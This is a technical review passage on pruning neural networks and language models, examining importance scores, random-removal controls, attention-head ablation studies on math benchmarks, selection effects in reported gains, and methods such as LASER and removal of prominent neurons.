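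The differences between the scores are larger in the 2019 paper. Across all the layers tested, the best version of the squared score had a correlation with measured importance of 0.97 on ResNet-101, 0.93 on DenseNet-201 and 0.999 on a version of VGG11. Magnitude reached 0.59, 0.30 and 0.81. However, Molchanov and colleagues defined importance as the squared change in loss, so the score had to predict only the size of each effect. It could reach a high correlation on this test without identifying which filters harm the network.

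A score can rank well and still be a poor guide to pruning. On ResNet-18, the squared Brain Damage score correlated well with measured importance, but using the signed score to choose deletions worked poorly. In a deep network the estimated curvature is negative for some parts, and deleting those parts made the network unstable.

One of the pruned networks, a ResNet-50 that had lost about a tenth of its weights, had an error of 23.57% on ImageNet, against 23.82% before pruning. Extra training is the likelier explanation, because the squared score cannot distinguish harmful filters from helpful ones. The researchers pruned and fine-tuned for 25 passes through the data and reported the best validation accuracy they saw. In the 2016 experiments, extra training alone had raised the unpruned VGG-16's accuracy on bird classification from 72.2% to 75%.

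### Random removal as a yardstick

An importance score is useful only if it selects what to remove better than random choice does. On a small classifier, Molchanov and colleagues found that removing the neurons with the smallest weights did as badly as removing random ones. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2022) compares seven criteria for choosing which filters to remove, with a random procedure setting how many to remove from each layer. After the pruned classifiers were retrained, their results were similar and no criterion was clearly best. More sophisticated criteria did not reliably beat summing the sizes of a filter's weights.

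Blalock and colleagues surveyed the pruning literature and pruned hundreds of models themselves. They concluded that the lack of standard benchmarks makes it hard to say which techniques are better, or how much progress the field has made in three decades.

Retraining may explain why the criteria look alike. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) proposes a way to test this even for direct ablation. Researchers choose the removals that give the lowest loss before retraining, choose others at random, retrain both, and count how often the random choice performs better. If it does so about half the time, the loss before retraining did not help them choose what to remove.

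Without retraining, removing attention heads at random does far more damage than removing heads chosen for their small effect on performance. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing random heads from GPT-2-XL raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.08 to 146.82 and lowered its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 61% to 20%. Removing heads selected for their small effect on a benchmark mostly preserved the score on that benchmark and sometimes improved it. The improvements are weak evidence of a gain because the same benchmark guided the selection, but the difference from random removal is much too large to be explained that way.

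A fair random control should also match the size of the intervention. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared deleting 1,000 chosen weights with deleting 1,000 random weights from the same matrices, with the same spread of magnitudes. Without this matching, a score could seem to pick out special weights when it had only picked out large ones.

### An audit of four reasoning models

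Importance scores also depend on which outputs the loss covers. For a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, the loss can cover the reasoning, the answer or both. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested this choice on two DeepSeek models distilled to reason at length, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and two ordinary instruction-following Qwen models of the same sizes.

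Mishra replaced each attention head's output with its average over a calibration set of 128 math problems that the model had solved correctly, and scored the head by how much this raised the loss on a chosen set of tokens. Mishra then deleted the lowest-scoring heads and tested the model on at least 500 new problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. To compare models fairly, Mishra deleted the number of heads that halved each model's accuracy when heads were scored on the reasoning tokens. This was 40 and 44 of 336 heads in the small models and 118 of 784 in the large ones.

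Scoring the answer tokens worked badly, although it is the obvious choice. On the 1.5-billion-weight models, accuracy was lower than when Mishra scored the reasoning tokens, by 27.6 points for the distilled model (95% interval 19 to 37) and 32.2 points for the ordinary one (26 to 39). Mishra repeated the experiment with five different calibration samples, and scoring the reasoning tokens gave higher accuracy every time in both models.

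Mishra's explanation is that the reasoning already contains the answer, so the model only has to copy it. All four models gave the answer tokens a probability above 99.6%, which put the loss so close to zero that removing most heads barely changed it. In the distilled models, a single head held more than 96% of the total importance, so the score kept that head from being pruned and ranked the rest almost arbitrarily. Mozer and Smolensky ran into much the same problem with squared error in 1988.

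A loss near zero can't be the whole explanation. In one control, Mishra removed the reasoning from the text and computed the scores on the answer alone. The answer was then hard to predict, so the loss was large, yet pruning by these scores was just as bad, with drops of 27.6 and 35.9 points. It seems to matter more that the score covers the tokens in which the model works out the answer.

Magnitude did worst. Removing the 40 heads with the smallest weights left the distilled small model with 1.2% accuracy, and pruning by magnitude also left accuracy at or near zero on the other three models.

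On the 7-billion-weight models the evidence is too noisy to support a conclusion. With three calibration samples instead of five, the ordinary model lost 20.5 points when the answers were scored, with an interval from −7 to 38. For the distilled model the difference was −1.1 points, and the three samples gave −7.2, +22.8 and −18.8. Mishra calls this result unresolved. Mishra also predicted before running the test that models with their importance concentrated in one head would lose the most. The results were roughly the opposite, but four models are too few to establish either pattern.

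### Single neurons and groups of a hundred

Mishra then looked for the smallest part of the network whose importance could be measured, using feedforward neurons from the distilled small model, which has about 250,000 of them. Removing one neuron typically changed the loss by 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that rounding errors alone can produce. Mishra also computed scores on two separate halves of the calibration set and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30, 0.78 for groups of 100, and above 0.8 for larger groups.

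Adding up the effects of removing single neurons also failed to predict the effect of removing them together. For each of 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra compared the sum of the single effects with the effect of removing the whole group. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, which predicted that removal would lower the loss, but removing the group raised the loss in 45 of them. The group effect was typically only about a tenth as large as the sum.

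Mishra attributes this to cancellation, in which neurons have opposing effects that don't simply add. Estimation error is another possible explanation. The single-neuron effects were estimated from the gradient, and their rank correlation with true ablation was only 0.65. These estimates ignore the curvature of the loss, which usually makes a removal more harmful than the gradient alone predicts. Errors too small to notice in one neuron could add up over 100 neurons and make every total negative. Under either explanation, a negative score for a single neuron is very weak evidence that removing it would help.

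The scores were informative for larger groups. Removing the 1% of neurons with the highest scores raised the loss by 0.70, while removing random groups raised it by at most 0.085. Mishra also tried to isolate neurons that matter specifically for reasoning by subtracting their importance on other text. Removing the top 1% by this adjusted score raised the loss by only 0.42, and the result was similar at 5% and 10%. The neurons that matter most for reasoning seem to be mostly the ones that also matter for other text.

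### Protecting heads by direct ablation

Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, used ablation of heads to guide the deletion of single weights. For each head h they measured Δ(h), the average rise in loss on reasoning problems when they switched it off. They took the median over several subsets of the problems, because a few examples sometimes produce huge rises. Then they converted Δ(h) into a factor between 1 and 10 and multiplied it by the weight's magnitude:

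I(h) = 1 + 9 · (Δ(h) − Δ_min) / (Δ_max − Δ_min)

s = |w| · I(h)

The weights of the feedforward networks get the average factor of the heads in their layer, which is a guess. The scores only partly reflect the sign of Δ. A head that does harm gets the lowest factor, 1, but keeps its large weights. For example, the method removes a weight of 0.04 in the most useful head, which scores 0.4, before a weight of 0.5 in the most harmful head, which scores 0.5. If one head has a far larger Δ than the rest, all the others get factors close to 1 and the method is nearly the same as magnitude pruning.

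Sheth and colleagues compared their method with Wanda on grade-school math (GSM8K), commonsense questions (StrategyQA) and science questions (ARC-Challenge), without retraining. Each cell gives their result, then Wanda's:

| Model | Weights removed | Math | Commonsense | Science | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 79.5% | 69.5% | 81.1% | 6.23 |
| | 10% | 71.5 / 59.5 | 65.5 / 65.0 | 74.2 / 68.7 | 8.44 / 8.37 |
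| | 20% | 65.4 / 72.1 | 63.1 / 60.5 | 70.8 / 43.9 | 9.57 / 8.70 |
| | 50% | 0.5 / 1.7 | 6.9 / 51.7 | 30.1 / 8.5 | 428 / 55.6 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 42.9% | 64.3% | 55.2% | 6.20 |
| | 10% | 45.7 / 46.4 | 65.3 / 65.1 | 34.2 / 34.0 | 5.85 / 5.83 |
| | 20% | 44.4 / 43.6 | 64.8 / 63.8 | 33.4 / 34.9 | 5.93 / 5.89 |
| | 50% | 27.3 / 11.5 | 53.0 / 49.5 | 52.6 / 44.7 | 10.5 / 9.82 |

With 10% or 20% of the weights removed, Sheth and colleagues' method had the higher accuracy in nine of twelve comparisons, but five of the nine wins were by one point or less. The scores also vary so erratically that a gap of several points is hard to trust. With Wanda, Llama scored 12.6 points higher on math after losing 20% of its weights than after losing 10%. Mistral's science score fell from 55% to 34% with the lightest pruning but was 53% with the heaviest. Sheth and colleagues counted an answer only if it appeared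 in the required format on the last line, so a change in formatting could change these scores without any change in reasoning. They attribute Llama's collapse at 50% pruning to the guessed factors for the feedforward weights.

Removing 10% of Mistral's weights improved its perplexity from 6.20 to 5.85 with one method and 5.83 with the other, and the model solved about three percentage points more of the math problems. Nobody retrained it, so extra training can't explain the gains. They were about equal with both methods, which suggests that measuring the heads wasn't the reason either. This version of Mistral had been further trained to follow instructions, while the perplexity test used Wikipedia text, so its training may not have matched the test. Sheth and colleagues didn't test random or magnitude pruning, which would have shown whether any light pruning has the same effect.

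### Perplexity and accuracy can disagree

The two kinds of measurement also rank the methods differently in the Llama table. At 20%, Wanda had the better perplexity but scored 27 points lower on the science comparison. One cause is that perplexity tests each prediction after the correct preceding text, while a model answering a question has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. Suppose an answer takes 200 tokens and a single mistake makes it wrong. If pruning raises the chance of a mistake from 0.1% to 0.5% per token, the share of right answers falls from 82% to 37%, but the average loss per token rises by only about 0.004.

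The most extreme case comes from *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026), a study of mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative feedforward networks, called experts, in each layer and send each token to only a few of them. Deleting a random half of the experts from a Qwen model improved its perplexity on unseen code from 5.38 to 4.82, but the share of programming problems it solved on the first attempt fell by 57.9 percentage points. The pruned model repeated itself when generating its own code.

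Perplexity can also rise while task results change little. In a different model from the same study, keeping only the half of the experts that handled the most traffic raised perplexity on general text from 26 to 92. Its results on two sets of coding problems fell by 3.7 and 0.8 points, differences that could be due to chance. When Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of LLaMA-2-70B with Wanda, perplexity rose from 3.12 to 3.98, but average accuracy over seven tasks went from 67.08% to 67.03%.

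*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi, 2026) describes a failure that neither perplexity nor a check of which parts survived would reveal. GPT-2 had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, a task that earlier research had traced to 26 of its attention heads. Deleting the 30% of neurons with the smallest weights left all 26 heads in place, but the heads that should have favored the right name now favored the wrong one. The model was right 17.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its perplexity was 74.6, about half that of a model that had lost random heads.

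The results in Mishra's audit are often less clear than its abstract, which says that perplexity barely changed when pruning by answer tokens ruined accuracy. On the distilled small model, pruning by answer tokens gave a loss on reasoning tokens 3.18 higher than pruning by the better scores, which multiplies perplexity by 24. Perplexity and accuracy clearly gave opposite results only for the ordinary 7-billion-weight model, where the accuracy gap was uncertain.

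Whether perplexity and accuracy disagree may depend on what the engineer optimized. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) compares seven algorithms for choosing which layers to delete. When the algorithms chose layers by perplexity, models with lower perplexity tended to be slightly more accurate (a median rank correlation of −0.27). When they chose layers by how clearly the model preferred right answers to wrong ones, models with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate. That correlation was positive in all six settings, with a median of 0.55. With seven algorithms per setting, these are only trends. When the calibration text and objective were held fixed, the different algorithms deleted much the same layers, which suggests that what an engineer measures matters more than which search algorithm they use.

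## Experiments that remove one attention head at a time

Importance scores estimate the effect of a removal. For attention heads, researchers can often measure that effect directly by ablation, because a language model has only hundreds or a few thousand heads. They set one head's output to zero, run the test, and restore the head before testing the next. Nobody retrains the model, so extra training can't explain a higher test score. The remaining explanations are that the head had fitted noise, that the training goal doesn't match the test, or that the best of many removals scored higher by chance.

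### Translation and BERT in 2019

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed one attention head at a time from two trained models. One translated English into French and had 16 heads per layer. The other was BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

The translation model's encoder, which reads the English sentence, had 96 heads. The intact model scored 36.05 BLEU, on a scale of 0 to 100. Removing a single encoder head changed the score significantly in only eight cases, and in four of those the score rose, by just 0.15 to 0.24 points. The significance test redrew the test sentences at random 1,000 times and used a 1% threshold. If no removal had a real effect, about one of the 96 would still pass by chance, so most of the eight effects are probably real.

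Removing a head raised the score in 71 of the 96 cases, mostly by less than 0.1. This doesn't mean that 71 heads lower performance, because the researchers compared every removal with the same intact score. If the intact model happened to do slightly worse than usual on these sentences, most altered models would look better.

Michel and colleagues also repeated the removals on a second, quite different test set for each model. The effects on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5, and the largest effects tended to be the same on both. This is good evidence that the larger effects depend on the heads and not on the choice of test set.

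They also reduced whole layers to a single head, choosing which head to keep on one dataset and measuring the score on another. The score didn't change significantly for half of the translation model's layers or for any of BERT's. The biggest exception was the last layer linking the French output to the English input, where keeping only the best head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU points.

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* reports that 20% of a translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's could be removed from across the model with no noticeable loss in performance. The heads were ranked for removal by a gradient-based score, which was faster and worked better than ranking them by the measured effect of removing each one alone.

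### Four models and 500 mathematics problems

*Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) reported much larger gains on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems in seven topics. It tested four models: the mathematics models Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. For every head in four layers of each model, the researchers made a variant without that head. This gave 48 variants of the smallest model, which has 12 heads per layer, and 400 across all four models.

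The paper's most striking example is head 0 in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Removing it raised accuracy on counting and probability from 63% to 79%, a gain of 16 percentage points that the paper reports as a 16% increase.

Removing a single head sometimes eliminated most of a model's accuracy. Without head 3 of layer 0, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved at most 12% of the problems in every topic, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on algebra fell from 94% to 2%. Nguyen and colleagues say that removing this head brought three models close to zero, and they compare the effect to earlier findings that deleting a single weight can ruin a language model. The third model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, kept somewhat more of its accuracy, falling from 97% to 36% on algebra and from 75% to 20% on precalculus. The results for the fourth model, Llama, cover only layers 5, 10, 15 and 31, so they don't include this test.

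The paper claims that removing heads gives consistent gains in all four models. As evidence, Nguyen and colleagues found the head removal that gave the highest accuracy for each topic and layer, then subtracted the intact model's accuracy on the same problems. Choosing the best removal almost guarantees a difference of zero or more, because with 12 to 32 heads in a layer, at least one removal will usually leave accuracy unchanged or raise it slightly, whether or not any head is harmful.

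### One changed word can change the answer

Removing a useless head can still change the score because these models write out a long solution before giving an answer. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the model's internal numbers can reverse their order. Everything the model writes after that point can then differ, including the final answer.

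Even rounding errors can change a model's answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on the same questions with greedy decoding, and changed only the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the number of questions per batch. These settings affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. In one example, the model's probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In another run, they were 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have", and the two answers diverged from that word on.

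Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models in the head experiments, had a standard deviation of 0.83 percentage points on MATH500 across 12 such settings. That is about four problems out of 500, with no change to the model. The variation nearly disappeared when the researchers used 32-bit numbers, which are more precise than the usual 16-bit ones. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) switched six models between two 16-bit formats and got different outputs for 49% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the model and test.

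Removing a head disturbs a model far more than rounding does, so we should expect some wrong answers to become right and some right ones to become wrong, even if the head is neither useful nor harmful.

### The best of 48

There are 38 counting and probability problems in MATH500. The intact Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 24 of them, and the best variant solved 30.

Suppose that no head matters and that all 38 problems are equally hard, so each variant has an independent 63% chance of solving each one. The variants' scores would then average about 24, with a standard deviation of √(38 × 0.63 × 0.37), or about 3 problems. The best of 48 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant would solve six or seven more problems than the intact model by luck alone, a gain of 16 to 18 percentage points.

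The real scatter is smaller, because a model gets some problems right nearly every time and others almost never. Nguyen and colleagues published the accuracy of every variant, so the scatter can be calculated. Apart from the variant without head 3 of layer 0, the variants solved between 19 and 30 problems, with an average of 25.1 and a standard deviation of 1.7. With that scatter, the best of the 47 should solve about 29 problems, five more than the intact model, and at least one variant would reach 30 about a quarter of the time. Counting and probability was also one of seven topics, tested in one of four models, so a striking example could have come from any of 28 combinations of topic and model.

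This shows that luck could have produced the 16-point gain, but not that it did. Some of the scatter of 1.7 problems may come from real differences between heads.

The paper's appendix gives scores for layer 21 of the same model, which are more informative because they allow a comparison over most of the test. Removing head 9 from this layer raised the counting and probability score even further, to 31 of 38. On the other 462 problems, however, that variant solved about 344, compared with about 346 for the intact model. The 12 variants for this layer averaged 345 on those problems, and the best solved 353. (These counts are calculated from rounded percentages, so they could be off by one or two.) On most of the test, then, removing a head from this layer made little or no difference on average, and the best variant did about as well as the best of 12 would be expected to do by chance.

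According to the appendix, removing a head from this model mostly improves accuracy. That is true for geometry, where 11 of the 12 removals in layer 21 beat the intact model's score of 20 out of 41, and the twelfth tied. The intact model probably scored a little low by chance on those 41 problems, since it seems unlikely that 11 of the 12 heads are bad for geometry. The opposite happened to Qwen2.5-7B on prealgebra, where the intact model solved 87% of the problems and most removals in layers 5 and 15 lowered the score.

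### Choosing a head for each question

Nguyen and colleagues' method, SPRINT, chooses which head to remove for each question instead of permanently deleting one head. They tested it on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using the 60 heads in layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25.

1. They took 1,500 training problems from MATH and 1,500 from GSM8K, the collection of grade-school word problems, and recorded which removals led to a right answer on each problem.
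2. They gave each head j a list of numbers vⱼ, and trained a small add-on to a text-embedding model that turns each question i into a list qᵢ of the same length.
3. Training moved each question closer to the heads whose removal had led to a right answer. It also pushed apart heads whose removals got the same questions right and wrong, so that the method wouldn't keep choosing near-duplicates.
4. For a new question, SPRINT finds the N nearest heads, removes them one at a time, and generates one greedy answer per removal.

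The main part of the training objective for question i is

−ln( Σⱼ∈Rᵢ e^(−‖qᵢ−vⱼ‖²) / Σⱼ e^(−‖qᵢ−vⱼ‖²) )

where Rᵢ is the set of heads whose removal gave a right answer. The fraction is close to 1 when the nearest heads are all in that set. An easy question that every variant solves teaches the method nothing, because then the fraction is always exactly 1.

The researchers measured the results with Pass@N, which counts a question as solved if any of the N answers is right. Pass@N never falls as N grows, and it can rise even if none of the variants is better than the intact model. If four answers each had a 70% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, Pass@4 would be about 99%. Scoring with Pass@N also requires knowing which of the N answers is right, which a user usually doesn't.

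SPRINT had a higher Pass@N than two alternatives for nearly all values of N, on both MATH500 and GSM8K. The advantage was largest when N was between 1 and 4. One alternative sampled N answers from the intact model at one of three temperatures (a higher temperature makes the model pick less probable tokens more often). The other removed heads chosen at random from those with the best record on the training problems.

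The N = 1 result is the most relevant here because it involves no choice among answers. It is better evidence than the 16-point gain because SPRINT learned from training problems which heads to remove, and the researchers tested it on different problems. But the comparison omits the intact model with greedy decoding, and sampling at the lowest temperature, 0.1, is close to greedy decoding but not the same.

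Three kinds of evidence would count against luck:

- **Separate questions.** SPRINT has this, but the tables of single removals don't, because Nguyen and colleagues picked the best head and measured its gain on the same problems.
- **Random heads.** The comparison with random choice in SPRINT is a partial control, as it draws only on heads that had done well in training. It tests whether matching heads to questions helps, and not whether removing heads does.
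- **Repeated runs.** The paper reports none. Greedy decoding uses no random seed, so a repeat would have to change something like the batch size. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers per question and reporting the average with error bars, or else using 32-bit numbers.

A few random heads are too few to serve as a control for a chosen head. In an experiment in the appendix to the audit of importance scores, Mishra removed one random early-layer head at a time from the 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model. Accuracy on 500 word problems changed by +0.4, −3.2 and +4.6 points in three trials. In the 7-billion-weight model, the changes were −1.2, +1.8 and −45.4 points. Mishra draws no conclusion from these results and suggests comparing a chosen head with 10 to 20 random heads from each group of layers.

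### Later experiments

The closest thing to a replication comes from Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, who tested three models with about three billion weights each. They removed every head separately and measured the effect on a discovery set, kept the ten best candidates, and tried every combination of up to three of them. That makes 175 combinations. They then fixed the best one and tested it on separate questions. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

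| Task | Test questions | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1,000 | +13.1 | +1.4 | +6.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 3,270 | +2.4 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 10,042 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 500 | +1.6 | +1.8 | +5.2 |

All 12 changes are gains. If the removals made no difference, the chance of that would be about 1 in 4,000, treating the 12 results as independent coin flips. The test questions played no part in choosing the best combination, so that choice can't inflate these numbers. Some of the individual gains are still weak evidence, such as the first two in programming, which are only eight and nine problems out of 500. The 13-point gain in arithmetic, 131 questions out of 1,000, is far too large to be luck.

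Nguyen, Bair and Kolter note that they haven't established whether a different discovery set would lead to the same heads or similar gains. They also don't report removing random heads for comparison. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) includes that comparison, but for removing many heads at once. The study scored heads with estimated Shapley values. Zeroing a small number of heads with extreme scores raised accuracy, but performance collapsed as more were zeroed. Zeroing random heads led only to a gradual decline.

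Measuring the probability of the right answer, instead of whether a generated answer is correct, also avoids the problem of changed words. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) sorts heads into those that help with a task, those that make no difference and those that interfere. Removing the interfering heads one after another raised the log-probability of the right answer until none were left. Unlike the simple design, the experiment also kept the other heads at settings fitted to the task.

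A gain on separate questions doesn't prove that the removed head was harmful, because random changes to a model can also help. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added a little random noise to all of a model's weights and found that many of the altered versions did better on a given task, especially in larger models.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains without changing any weights. Each variant added a fixed random preference for some words over others to the model's output scores. With selection and a vote among 50 variants, a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 63.3% to 81.3%. Adding noise to the weights instead, with the same number of variants, gave 74.7%. Voting among answers sampled from the unchanged model, with no selection, gave 77.7%, so most of the gain came from having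 many different answers to choose from. SPRINT's results for large N could come from the same effect, and random word preferences would be a useful control.

A head can also harm performance on one task for reasons other than chance. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter prove this for a small attention model with three heads, trained on two tasks that share an input U. Task A requires the model to ignore U, while task B requires it to multiply U by a number a. The model has no information about which task it is given, so it learns to multiply U by a/2, and each task has a squared error of a²/4.

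They show that training from small random weights puts nearly all of the response to U in a single head. With probability 4/9, that head does nothing else that either task needs. Removing it then makes the response to U zero, which is correct for task A and wrong for task B. With a = 2, the error falls from 1 to 0 on task A and rises from 1 to 4 on task B.

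## Removals chosen to improve one task

In the small attention model of Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, removing one head eliminated the error on one task but doubled the average error across the two tasks. For someone who needs only the first task, that is an improvement. A language model learns thousands of tasks from the same text, so many more such trades are possible.

### Why one task can gain

Write the training loss as a weighted average over tasks,

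L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

where Lₜ is the loss on task t and pₜ is that task's share of the training text. A minimum of L only requires the slopes of the separate task losses, multiplied by their shares, to add up to zero along each weight, and each of them can be large. The Taylor argument that deleting a weight at a minimum cannot lower the loss therefore applies to the average and not to any single task.

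Suppose 1% of the training text belongs to task A, whose loss is ½w² for some weight w, and the loss on the rest is ½(w − 1)². Training settles at w = 0.99, close to the value of 1 that is best for the rest. Deleting the weight sets it to 0, which lowers the loss on task A from 0.49 to 0 but raises the loss on the rest from almost 0 to 0.5. The overall training loss rises a hundredfold.

If a gain comes from such a trade, the removal should make the model a little worse on its own training text. Researchers can check this for few language models, because developers seldom publish their training text.

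### Dropping small components of a matrix

GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, does allow it, because its training text is a public collection called the Pile. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, used it to test a method called LASER, which removes parts of a weight matrix that are not individual weights. Any matrix W is a sum of simpler ones:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

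In this singular value decomposition, each uᵢ and vᵢ is a unit vector, and the sizes σᵢ are ordered from largest to smallest. LASER keeps the first k terms and drops the rest. No other matrix made of k such terms is closer to the original.

For example, the matrix [[3, 1], [1, 3]] is the sum of [[2, 2], [2, 2]], which has size 4, and [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], which has size 2. Dropping the smaller term leaves [[2, 2], [2, 2]]. This changes all four entries and sets none to zero, but the new matrix can be described with fewer numbers, so the step removes parameters in a looser sense than pruning does.

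Applying LASER means trying many combinations of layer, matrix and share of terms to keep, then using the best one. Sharma and colleagues tested GPT-J on CounterFact, a set of factual questions with one-token answers, such as the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux (French). Reducing matrices in a single layer raised accuracy from 13.3% to 24.1% with no further training. The gains came mainly from reducing feedforward matrices in later layers, from about layer 20 of 27. Reducing them in early layers hurt performance, while the attention matrices could lose most of their terms with little effect.

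Reducing a feedforward input matrix raised perplexity on the Pile from 4.8 to 5.0, and reducing an output matrix raised it to 4.9. These are increases in loss of about 0.04 and 0.02. The model got slightly worse at what training had optimized and much better at the quiz, as expected from the weighted-average argument.

Searching over many combinations can produce improvements by luck. But as the researchers dropped more terms, questions moved from wrong to right and stayed right, which counts against luck because random disturbances would also have turned right answers into wrong ones. The model also became more consistent on questions it already got right, with the share answered correctly in every paraphrase rising by about 25 percentage points.

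Where LASER corrected an answer, the full model had mostly produced a very common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small terms, the model produced either common words or a wrong answer of the right kind. They think the large terms favor the right answer while the small ones favor something else, and the sum is often wrong. Guessing a common word is sensible when predicting ordinary text, so a component that does this can reduce the training loss and still cause errors on factual questions.

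*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) describes the same pattern of correct answers replacing generic words, and reports that the best share of terms to keep was below a fifth on many datasets. The facts that benefited most appear rarely in GPT-J's training text. Dropping terms cannot add a fact, so the model must already have stored these facts, and LASER made them easier to retrieve.

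### Switching off the most prominent neurons

Pruning normally starts with the parts that matter least. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, started with the neurons that contribute most to a model's answer. They suspected that some of these implement shortcuts, for instance linking a keyword to an answer, which worked on the training text and mislead the model on a new task. Their method needs ten example questions from the task:

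1. For each question q, record M(q), the highest score that the model gives to any next token. (These scores, called logits, are the numbers from which the model computes its probabilities.)
2. For each neuron j, scale its weights from zero up to their trained value ŵⱼ, and average the slope of M along the way.
3. Average the results over the ten questions and rank the neurons in each layer.
4. Zero the highest-ranking 5% of neurons in one layer and measure accuracy. Repeat with 10%, 15% and so on up to 40%, then do the same for every other layer.
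5. Keep the layer and share with the highest accuracy.

The score in step 2 is an integrated gradient:

IG(j, q) = ŵⱼ ∫₀¹ ∂M(q; αŵⱼ)/∂wⱼ dα

The integral uses the slope along the whole path, whereas gradient-times-weight scores use only the slope at the trained weight (α = 1). If only one neuron changes, the integral equals the exact difference between M with and without that neuron. In practice, a finite sum approximates the integral. Llama-2-7B has 352,256 feedforward neurons and the computation took 4.4 seconds per question, so it presumably scaled many neurons together. In that case, each score is a share of a joint effect.

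A high importance score means that a neuron has a large influence on the output, which can help or harm performance. Suppose a model gives answer A a score of 5.0 and answer B a score of 4.6, and one neuron contributes 0.7 to A and 0.1 to B. Without that neuron, the scores are 4.3 and 4.5, so the model answers B. If B is correct, the neuron was causing an error, but its integral would be the same if A were correct. Steps 4 and 5 therefore need the correct answers to identify the harmful neurons.

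Ali and colleagues tested four models. These are the accuracies for Llama-2-7B-chat, an older model from Meta:

| Task | Test questions | Dense | Random neurons removed | Prominent neurons removed | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (NLI) | 5,010 | 63.11% | 63.22% | 63.78% | 90.07% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 14,000 | 44.90% | 44.10% | 49.68% | – |
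| Positive or negative review (SST2) | 872 | 88.63% | 88.65% | 93.54% | 96.70% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 3,270 | 70.52% | 70.51% | 78.12% | 88.75% |
| Choosing a cause or effect (COPA) | 500 | 70.80% | 66.00% | 74.40% | – |

The gain on MMLU is about 670 questions, far more than chance differences between test sets could produce. The gain on NLI is about the size of the sampling error. In three newer models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, removing prominent neurons raised accuracy in all 18 comparisons, by 0.6 to 10.3 points.

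These gains involved no retraining, and lucky selection cannot have inflated them, because the ten examples used to choose the removals came from the training questions. Surprisingly, ten examples were enough. Combining 32 layers with eight shares of neurons gives 256 candidates, and ten questions allow only 11 different scores, so many candidates must tie. Yet across five draws of ten examples, the pruned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.9% accuracy on BoolQ, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, against 75.2% for the dense model. Zeroing anywhere from 10% to 35% of the neurons also gave more than 80%, so apparently many different removals help on this task.

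Another of their experiments supports this. Accuracy on BoolQ rose further, to 85.3%, when they used only examples that the dense model had already answered correctly. The dense model gets all ten of these examples right, so no removal can score higher on them. Either other examples guided the choice of layer, or a removal that merely keeps those ten answers right is likely to improve accuracy anyway.

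The improvement may come from correcting a bias toward "yes" or "no". If a model gives one answer too often, weakening the neurons that support that answer can correct the balance without improving the model's understanding of the question. Ali and colleagues report only accuracy, so we cannot tell from their results whether the improvement came from correcting this bias or from removing shortcuts.

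The random control is also weaker than it looks, because removing random neurons apparently changed almost no answers. For the three newer models, accuracy stayed the same to the second decimal in 12 of 18 comparisons and moved by at most 0.04 points in the others. The control therefore shows only that the prominent neurons have more influence than random ones, and the method selected them for their influence. A more informative control would use other neurons whose removal disturbs the model's outputs equally strongly.

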